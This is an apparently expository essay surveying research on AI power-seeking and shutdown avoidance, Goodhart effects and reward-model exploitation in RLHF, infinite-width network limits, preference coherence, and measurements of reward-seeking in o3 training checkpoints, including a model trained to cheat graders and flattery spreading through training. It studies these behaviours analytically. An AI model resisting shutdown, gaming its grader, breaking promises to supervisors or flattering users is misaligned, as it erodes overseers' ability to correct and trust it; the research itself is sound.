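As γ tends to 1, rewards along the way stop mattering and an optimal agent maximizes its long-run average reward, so we only need to compare the places where it can end up. Turner and colleagues prove that such an agent tends not to stay forever in any given state. This applies to the middle of an empty room as much as to shutdown, but a robot can pass through the middle of a room and leave again. It can't leave shutdown, so it can only avoid staying there forever by never entering it.

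Foresight also makes reversible choices less important. If two states can each be reached from the other in one step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their power differs by at most 1 − γ. This bound is 0.01 at γ = 0.99 and approaches zero as γ approaches 1, so in the limit only steps that the agent cannot undo affect its power.

Even when the limit is regular, how close γ must be to 1 for the limit to be a good approximation depends on how long the agent has to wait for its other options. Suppose, for example, that an agent can shut down now or walk for ten steps without reward and then settle in the best of four places. Shutdown and the four places have independent random rewards between 0 and 1, which the agent then receives at every step. With unlimited foresight, surviving is better in 80 per cent of cases. At γ = 0.99 it is better in 72 per cent, and at γ = 0.9 in only 28 per cent.

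For any single reward function in a finite environment, the set of optimal policies stops changing once γ is close enough to 1. This result doesn't apply to the stopping example, which needs infinitely many states. But no single γ is close enough for every reward function, so the convergence is not uniform. Suppose an agent can take either a reward of 1 once or a reward of d at every step. It should choose the second only if d is greater than 1 − γ, so γ must be above 0.99 if d is 0.01 and above 0.9999 if d is 0.0001.

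In their discussion, Turner and colleagues also conjecture that with γ near 1, optimal policies tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents. They haven't proved this, and they say they do not yet understand formally when power-seeking in their sense disempowers anyone else.

### Agents that are not optimal

No trained system follows an optimal policy in a complicated environment, so a result about optimal agents might not apply to any real one. Turner and Tadepalli replace optimality with a much weaker condition, which applies to any procedure that turns a setting, such as a reward function, into a decision. The procedure is *retargetable* from a set of outcomes A to a set B if every setting that leads to A can be rearranged into n different settings that lead to B, and no two settings that lead to A can be rearranged into the same one. Then at least n times as many settings lead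 to B as to A.

An agent that always picks the most valuable outcome in Pac-Man is retargetable from death to survival, with n = 2. So is one that reads a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1. An agent that always chooses death is not retargetable. The proof doesn't require foresight or intelligence, so a training process could be retargetable without producing anything close to an ideal agent.

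The pattern persists through large changes in how the agent decides, which is the kind of robustness physicists look for in universality. But the condition is so weak that even an agent that chooses its outcome at random satisfies it. That agent survives two thirds of the time only because two of the three outcomes involve surviving, which we would not call seeking power. For a stronger conclusion, we need to know how a particular system responds to its goals. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more useful training methods will also be more retargetable.

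Turner argued in 2022 that training does not necessarily produce a system whose goal is to get reward. Reward adjusts the network during training, but in new situations the network may do something other than seek reward. Counting reward functions is therefore not the same as counting the goals that trained systems end up with.

### What the count leaves out

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts the mathematics but denies that it supports the argument for catastrophe. That argument requires many kinds of agents to pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. This does not follow from power being useful. Money is useful for many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank for it, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law.

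Thorstad first objects that the theorems address the wrong step. They suggest that an agent with harmful plans would resist being switched off, but not that agents will have harmful plans. An agent that wants to save whales also has more power, as the theorems define it, when it is better able to save them.

The second objection modifies the fork by replacing shutdown with *Dreamland*, a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. Each state stands for something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 1,000 states and all rewards are independent and random, there is a more than 99 per cent chance that the best state to stay in is in Dreamland. By the logic of the count, most agents would choose to go there. If, as one could reply, a sensible agent would value all these states about equally and treat Dreamland like shutdown, then the number of states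 doesn't tell us what the agent will do, and the original argument about shutdown relied on that number.

This objection is strong, because the theorem about Dreamland is as sound as the theorem about shutdown, yet the two lead to opposite predictions about practically the same choice. The result therefore holds if we change the agent, but not if we change how we divide the world into states. AIXI has a similar weakness, since its behaviour depends on the choice of universal machine.

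Thorstad's last objection is that rearranged goals may not be goals the agent could easily have had. Suppose an agent prefers to shut down because shutdown has a reward of 3, each place in the left-hand room has 2, each place in the right-hand room has 1, and the remaining three states have 0. Shutdown is the single best long-run choice in only about 19 per cent of the rearrangements of these rewards, but the agent's preference would be a lucky accident only if training picked rearrangements at random. Thorstad compares this with someone who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. This person could commit many more crimes than there are ways to help, but that does not make it likely that they would have become a criminal.

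Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify good rewards. Correcting for this could make agents seem either more or less inclined to stay on. Developers train agents to finish tasks, and an agent cannot finish a task after it has been shut down, so training might favour staying on more strongly than random goals do. Counting rearrangements cannot show whether it does, because that depends on the training.

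Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also starts from randomly selected desires, and finds that rationality alone still produces some biases. Agents tend to prefer choices that leave less to chance and that preserve their current desires. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping options open, but argues that disempowering people might close off options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but the claim may have limited predictive use, since an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they give.

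### Choosing by an imperfect score

Selection raises a different problem, because it picks the options with the highest scores, which are not necessarily the best. Suppose each option's score is its true value plus an independent error, and true values are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The expected true value of an option with a given score then depends on how the errors are distributed.

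If the errors follow the same normal curve, an option with score t has an expected true value of t/2. If the errors follow a Cauchy distribution, which has much heavier tails, the expected true value is about 2/t for large t. The table also includes a two-sided exponential distribution, whose tails are heavier than the normal's but lighter than the Cauchy's.

| Score | Normal error | Exponential error | Cauchy error |
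|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 50.00 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

The three columns have similar values at low scores. As the score rises, the expected true value grows without bound in the first column, levels off in the second and falls back towards zero in the third. With Cauchy errors, an extremely high score almost always comes from a huge error, so the option with that score is no better than one picked at random.

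This happens well before the limit. The highest-scoring of 1,000 options has an expected true value of about 2.3 with normal errors and about 0.006 with Cauchy errors.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of the results in the first and last columns. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. If the errors are independent of the true values and have sufficiently heavier tails, the expected true value of options above a threshold falls back to the overall average as the threshold rises. If the errors have light enough tails and the true values have no upper limit, that expected value grows without bound. Exponential errors are light-tailed by the usual definition, but not light enough for the second theorem.

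### A penalty that heavy tails get around

Kwa and colleagues are mainly interested in *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a common way to train language models. Developers train a *reward model* to predict which answers people will prefer, then train the language model to get high scores from it. To limit the damage from errors in the reward model, they usually add a penalty proportional to the KL divergence, a measure of how far the language model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original model.

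When scores have heavy tails, a model can get an enormous average score with almost no KL penalty. Suppose the original model's chance of scoring above t is 1/t², so it scores above 10,000 once in 100 million answers. If training raises this to once in 1,000 answers, the average score goes up by at least 10, while the KL divergence is only about 0.01. Raising the frequency of scores above a million to once in 100,000 answers also adds at least 10 to the average, with a KL divergence of about 0.00015. If scores followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, adding 10 to the average would require a KL divergence of at least 50.

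Kwa and colleagues prove that if the distribution of scores is heavy-tailed, some model has an average score as high as we like and a KL divergence from the original model as small as we like. If the extreme scores come from errors, this model's answers may be no better on average than the original's. They do not claim that training will always find such a model, since many others also score well and the outcome depends on the training process. Developers can rule out this failure by capping the reward.

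### Which tails do reward models have?

Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 random strings of text, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts that a language model had written. The smaller model's scores looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores for the written texts. Starling's scores for the random strings were harder to classify.

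Samples of this size show little about events rarer than about 1 in 30,000, so the researchers also used a search method to find text that Starling would score unusually highly. The best text they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. It was so improbable that a language model producing it 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 from the original model, while raising the average score by only about 0.02. If the scores had a heavy tail, a much larger gain would have been possible at a much smaller KL divergence.

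This is good evidence that these two models did not have the kind of tail that makes the penalty useless, but weak evidence about the much larger systems of 2026 or about rewards from other sources, such as money earned or tasks completed. Kwa and colleagues warn that heavy-tailed quantities are common in the real world and that future rewards could have heavy-tailed errors.

Light tails alone also don't prevent true performance from falling. Kwa and colleagues cite 2023 experiments by Gao and colleagues in which true performance began to fall once the KL divergence grew too large. This would not happen if values and errors were independent and normal. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption seems to be false in practice.

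If both distributions in the example stay normal, but the errors have a spread of 2 and a correlation of −0.6 with true value, the expected true value is −0.077 times the score. Stricter selection then makes the result steadily worse, even without heavy tails. This could happen if a reward model overrated flattery and flattering answers tended to have less substance.

A limit on the size of the errors has the opposite effect. Suppose the errors are independent and follow the Cauchy distribution, except that none is larger than 1,000 in either direction. An option with a score of 1,004 must have a true value of at least 4, and true value rises without bound as scores rise further. But only about one option in 400 billion scores above 1,004. The highest-scoring of a thousand options still has an expected true value close to zero, just as it did without the limit. To predict the effect of selection,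 we therefore need to know how errors are distributed and how they relate to true value at the scores that selection actually reaches.

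## What measurements of real networks and models show

Although nobody can build an agent with unlimited intelligence to compare real ones with, researchers can work out how some neural networks with infinitely many neurons would behave, then train finite networks to see how close they come.

### Two infinite networks

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. Each connection between neurons has a weight, and training changes the weights in small steps to reduce the network's errors on a set of examples. The *learning rate* sets the size of the steps. The limit parameter here is the *width*, the number of neurons in each layer.

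Arthur Jacot and colleagues showed in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) that training becomes much simpler in the limit of infinite width. If f(x) is the network's output for the input x, and θ runs over all the weights, the *neural tangent kernel* is

K(x, x′) = Σ (∂f(x)/∂θ) × (∂f(x′)/∂θ)

The neural tangent kernel measures how much a training step on the example x′ changes a network's output for x. The kernel of a finite network changes during training, but in the infinite-width limit it stays constant. In that limit, when training minimizes the squared error, the output follows a linear equation, and the error on each pattern in the data shrinks as e^(−λt), where λ is the strength of that pattern in the kernel. A pattern with λ = 0.1 takes a hundred times as long to learn as one with λ = 10.

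A constant kernel means the network learns no new *features*, which are things that neurons respond to, such as an edge or an ear in a picture. The infinite network only learns how to combine the random features it started with, and *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes it as effectively a fixed feature extractor.

A very simple network shows why width has this effect. It has one input, one layer of n neurons and one output. Neuron i has an incoming weight wᵢ and an outgoing weight aᵢ, and for an input of 1 the output is

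f = (a₁w₁ + … + aₙwₙ) / √n

The kernel K is then the average of a² + w² over the neurons. Suppose K starts at 2 and the output f at 0, and we train the network in very small steps until f is 3. The quantity K² − 4f²/n stays constant during training, so K ends at 2√(1 + 9/n). With 10,000 neurons, a typical weight moves by only about 0.015, because the change in output is spread over so many weights.

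If we instead divide the sum by n rather than √n, and multiply the learning rate by n to compensate, each weight has to move much further to bring the output to 3. This time K² − 4f² stays constant, where K is still the average of a² + w², so K ends at 2√10 whatever the width.

| Width n | Rise in K, dividing by √n | Rise in K, dividing by n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 216% |
| 100 | 4.4% | 216% |
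| 10,000 | 0.045% | 216% |
| Limit | 0 | 216% |

In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Yang and Hu (2020) proved a general version of this for deep networks. With the standard scaling, a network cannot learn features in the infinite-width limit unless its outputs grow without bound. Dividing the outputs by a further √n and keeping the learning rate constant makes feature learning possible. Rescaling the first layer as well lets every layer learn features, and they call the resulting scaling the *maximal update parametrization*.

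So "an infinitely wide network" can refer to different limit systems, depending on how the finite networks grow, as with Norton's capsules and ellipsoids.

The convergence in the first column is not uniform either. If the target is 300 instead of 3, K rises by 216 per cent even with 10,000 neurons, so no single width is large enough for every target.

### How close real widths come

In 2019 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues tested the limit without feature learning on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes. They calculated the exact kernel of an infinitely wide network with 11 layers and used it to classify the pictures. About 77 per cent of its answers were right, then a record for a method of this kind. The corresponding finite network did about 6 percentage points better. The infinite network therefore gives a fair estimate of the finite one's accuracy, but it lacks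 something that improves performance.

Yang and Hu calculated the feature-learning limit for two tasks that depend heavily on features: learning which words occur in similar contexts, and recognizing handwritten characters from only a few examples. The feature-learning limit did better than the fixed-kernel limit on both tasks, and finite networks came closer to the feature-learning limit as they got wider.

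If networks approach this limit quickly, the best training settings for a narrow network should also suit a wide one. In 2022 Yang, Hu and colleagues tuned settings such as the learning rate on a language model with 40 million parameters, then used those settings to train one with 6.7 billion. The large model did better than the published results for a GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took 7 per cent as much computing power as the training.

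In 2023, Nikhil Vyas and colleagues trained feature-learning networks of different widths on a steady supply of new examples and compared their behaviour. On an enlarged version of CIFAR-10, networks of realistic width had almost the same learning curves throughout training, and their predictions for individual pictures also agreed. On harder tasks, including language modelling, the networks behaved similarly early in training but diverged later. Part of the difference came from the random starting weights and shrank when the researchers averaged several networks. But an average of narrow networks still did worse than a single wide one, so narrowness also caused a systematic error.

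Width alone therefore does not determine whether a network is close to the limit. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (2026) describes the usual order of limits, in which width goes to infinity while the number of training steps and the batch size (the number of examples per step) stay fixed. That limit matches wide networks on simple tasks like CIFAR-10, but it is too optimistic when the total amount of data is large relative to model size. This is often true of language models, for which a well-known rule of thumb from 2022 recommends about 20 tokens of training text per parameter.

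*Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) centers on α, the ratio of training examples to neurons per layer. The fixed-kernel limit corresponds to α = 0. A network with 1,000 neurons per layer and 50,000 training images has α = 50, and reducing α to 0.01 would take five million neurons per layer. When α is around 1, performance can differ strongly from the infinite-width prediction. In ordinary fully connected networks, multiplying the kernel by a single number accounts for most of the difference. Convolutional networks, which process images region by region, need a more complicated correction.

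*Microscopic and collective signatures of feature learning in neural networks* (2025) finds that training changes the distance between classes inside the network when width and the number of examples grow in proportion, whereas in the fixed-kernel limit it leaves that distance unchanged. A peak in the distance, which is one sign of feature learning, becomes more prominent as α increases and disappears if the researchers shuffle the labels.

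Most practical networks learn features, even though they use something close to the standard scaling, whose infinite-width limit learns none. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) tentatively attributes this to their finite width and to training steps larger than the theory of the limit allows. Reasoning from that limit alone would miss feature learning, which is one of the main reasons deep learning works.

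Theorists have begun to prove links in the other direction. *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) proves, stated informally, that an infinitely wide network can learn a task from a polynomial amount of data exactly when some network of polynomial width can perform it accurately. "Polynomial" means bounded by a fixed power of quantities such as the number of inputs, d. The power in the proof grows with the number of layers. For d = 1,000, a width of d² is a million neurons, while a width of d¹⁰ is 10³⁰.

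Theorists can take other limits besides infinite width, such as infinitely small training steps and infinitely long training. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues that theorists need to clarify how these limits interact before they can connect their theory to modern practice.

### Consistent answers to questions about preferences

For intelligence itself, there is no infinite system whose behaviour can be calculated, so researchers can only look for trends. They most often test the claim that more capable systems behave more coherently, meaning that their behaviour better fits one consistent set of preferences. Krueger's convergent rationality predicts this trend.

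Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for it in language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer. They put the questions in both orders, in case a model favoured whichever option came first. They then fitted a statistical model in which each outcome has an average value μ and a spread σ, so that the probability of choosing A over B is

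Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal curve below z. If A has an average value of 1, B has 0 and both have a spread of 1, a model should choose A about 76 per cent of the time. The better this formula fits all of a model's choices, the closer those choices come to a single scale of value.

The fit was better in more capable models. Circular preferences, like the ones among tea, coffee and juice, also became rarer, falling below 1 per cent of sampled triples in the largest models. Random answers would make 25 per cent of triples circular. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models came closer to valuing a lottery at the probability-weighted average value of its prizes, as expected utility theory requires.

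This is evidence of a trend, but 500 outcomes form about 20.7 million triples, so even a rate of 1 per cent would mean about 207,000 of them are circular.

The trend also has other possible explanations. A small model may give inconsistent answers because it misreads long descriptions, so the improvement may partly reflect better reading comprehension. A model that always picks the first option looks indifferent between all outcomes, because it chooses each one half the time when the researchers combine the two orders. The questions also force a choice, so they can produce a ranking where a model would otherwise have declined to give one.

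More importantly, the questions are about what a model would prefer, and its answers may not match what it does on a task, just as people's survey answers often don't match their behavior.

### Systematic and random errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, reached a conclusion that sounds like the opposite. They asked whether very capable AI systems will fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess", with failures that serve no goal at all. To find out, they gave models the same task many times and split the errors into two parts:

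error = bias² + variance

Bias is the systematic part of the error, the distance between the average answer and the right one. Variance is the random part, the scatter of the answers around their average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance.

The study mainly used a version based on KL divergence, but its results were similar with squared errors, which are easier to follow. For a question with four options, the right answer can be written as (1, 0, 0, 0), and the table gives the average squared distance from that answer.

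| Answers over many attempts | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong option | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Right 10% of the time, otherwise the same wrong option | 1.62 | 0.18 | 10% |
| Right 70% of the time, otherwise the same wrong option | 0.18 | 0.42 | 70% |
| Right 70% of the time, each wrong option 10% | 0.12 | 0.48 | 80% |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025, and usually took at least 30 samples per question. The tasks included difficult science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench) and questions about AI safety.

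The clearest result is that error-incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Those questions also tend to be harder, so the researchers compared different attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median length. The longer attempts had clearly higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy.

This does not show that longer reasoning causes the scatter, because a model may reason for longer on attempts that are already going wrong. Raising the reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4, which suggests that length is at least partly a symptom.

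Hägele and colleagues sorted the MMLU questions into groups by how long the largest Qwen3 model in the study, with 32 billion parameters, reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. As models grew, error-incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, where the researchers call the trend noisy.

They found a clearer effect in an artificial task. They trained networks of various sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function, then let each network continue from its own previous steps. Larger networks got closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell much faster than their variance. The researchers interpret this to mean that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to keep a long sequence of steps on course.

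Averaging several attempts reduces variance, the random part of the error. The researchers took 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size. If variance starts at 80 per cent of the error, averaging 32 attempts reduces it to about 11 per cent of the error that remains. An agent acting in the world usually can't average attempts, because it can't undo an action and try again.

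On this basis, Hägele and colleagues predict that advanced systems doing hard tasks will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. The measure gives only limited support for that prediction. In the second and third rows of the table, the model makes the same mistake whenever it is wrong, yet error-incoherence rises from 10 to 70 per cent because the model is right more often. When a model has only one recurring mistake on a question, its error-incoherence on that question equals its accuracy. Across a set of questions, the score depends on how the errors are distributed, and it is zero for a model that gets some questions right every time and makes the same mistake every time on each of the others.

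Scattered errors can also serve a consistent goal. Someone trying to fail an exam can pick a different wrong answer each time, and would look highly incoherent by this measure. Conversely, a model that gives the same circular preferences every time would look coherent, because its answers have no variance.

Mazeika and colleagues measured whether a model's answers about many outcomes fit one ranking, and Hägele and colleagues measured whether repeated attempts at one task go wrong in the same way. A model could improve on the first measure and get worse on the second, so the two studies do not contradict each other.

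### Extending a trend

Hägele and colleagues fitted power laws to bias and variance in order to judge which would dominate asymptotically. An invented example shows how much that depends on terms too small to notice. Let s be the size of a model compared with the smallest one tested, and suppose that

bias² = 0.9 × s^(−0.6) and variance = 0.1 × s^(−0.3)

The random share of the error then rises towards 100 per cent. Adding a constant 0.001 to bias² represents a flaw in the training objective that larger models do not correct.

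| Size s | Random share, no flaw | Random share, with flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 47% | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 88% | 56% |
| 10⁹ | 98% | 17% |
| 10¹² | 99.8% | 2% |

The two cases look nearly the same in measurements up to a size of 1,000, but their limits are opposite. Such a flaw could plausibly occur. Hägele and colleagues separate errors in pursuing the training objective from errors in the objective itself, and worry that the second kind would dominate if the first kind and variance both went to zero. They believe the objectives in their own tasks had no meaningful flaws, so their trends cannot show how important such flaws will be elsewhere.

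In the first case, the amount of random error falls by a factor of about 4,000 over the range of the table, even as its share of the total error approaches 100 per cent. Variance can therefore dominate in the limit when there are almost no errors left.

A trend over a finite range is good evidence about sizes inside that range, and usually about sizes a little beyond it. Extrapolating to a limit requires a reason to think the same law continues to hold. Physicists have such a reason for magnets, because finite-size scaling predicts how the rounded peak should change with size, and they can check this prediction in a system with a known exact solution. Nobody has a comparable theory of how coherence changes with size.

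### Siding with the grader

Researchers have also followed individual models through training. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts tasks, a grader (often another program) scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do the task, or it may learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward, which is called *reward-seeking*. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards the right things.

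*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate them. Telling a model what its grader likes is unreliable because the model may distrust the claim, so the researchers instead trained it further on invented articles, papers and textbooks that treated the claim as a known fact.

For example, a programmer can build a list in Python with a loop or with a more compact list comprehension. One copy of the model learned that graders reward comprehensions while its developers prefer loops. A second copy learned the reverse. The *grader gap* is the difference in how often the two copies use comprehensions. If the first copy uses them in 70 per cent of its programs and the second in 40 per cent, the gap is 30 points in the grader's favour. The comparison uses two copies because a model taught only one of these beliefs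 might write more comprehensions just because it had read a lot about them.

The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a single capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. The gap tended to grow as training progressed. It stayed small and comparatively flat when the researchers set two other authorities against each other, such as users and developers, so training had not simply made the model more obedient to everyone.

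The late version's honesty also depended more on the grader. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a tool it needs to finish the task. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether it had learned that graders reward honesty or finishing the task. This made only a small difference to the early version.

The researchers checked the method on a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had deliberately trained to cheat its graders. Its average grader gap on comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. This is good evidence that the gap measures what it is supposed to.

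It is unclear how general the trend is. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports an increase over the o3 run on "some coding and alignment tasks". *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a blog post by vigji (4 December 2026), describes an attempt to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce it, or the effect may depend on something particular to o3.

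### Why variety might matter

A day earlier, van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research had published a related theory. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) sets out a mathematical framework for the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several models and training set-ups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

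A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose training has 24 rounds, and each round doubles the weight of any strategy that succeeds. A local trick works in one environment, while a general strategy works in all of them but starts with about a millionth (2⁻²⁰) of the trick's weight. If all 24 rounds take place in one environment, both strategies double 24 times and the trick keeps its lead. If the rounds are spread evenly over several environments, each local trick gets fewer doublings, while the general strategy still gets all 24.

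| Environments | Doublings for each local trick | Doublings for the general strategy | Which is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24 | trick, by a factor of about a million |
| 4 | 6 | 24 | trick, by a factor of 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 24 | neither |
| 12 | 2 | 24 | general strategy, by a factor of 4 |

The essay *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a more detailed toy model. In this model, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominate, however unlikely it is at the start, and the variety required follows a simple scaling law.

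The calculation applies to anything that transfers between environments, including arithmetic and careful planning, so it does not show that reward-seeking in particular will win. Whether reward-seeking wins depends on how well it works compared with other general strategies, including trying to do each task as the developers intended.

A trait can also spread without helping at all. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses this with the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe evolution. If each possible answer has a fixed trait score s, and ω is the factor by which one training step multiplies that answer's frequency, then

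change in the average trait = Cov(ω, s)

Cov, the covariance, measures how much the two quantities vary together. Suppose that half of a model's answers are correct, and that 60 per cent of the correct answers and 40 per cent of the wrong ones are flattering, so that 50 per cent of all answers are flattering. One training step multiplies the frequency of correct answers by 1.2 and of wrong answers by 0.8. The covariance is 0.02, so flattery rises to 52 per cent, although the grader did not score it.

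The rise in flattery slows after that first step as wrong answers become rare. If each later step again multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1.5, flattery reaches 59.7 per cent after ten steps and never passes 60 per cent, its share among the correct answers. Extending the first step in a straight line would put it at 100 per cent after 25 steps. The equation holds exactly at every step of this example, but to predict where the trait ends up, we also need to know how the covariance changes.

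The grader gap must also level off, since it cannot exceed 100 points. The o3 versions show that it was still tending upwards late in one run, but they don't show whether a longer run would bring it close to 100 or leave it about the same.
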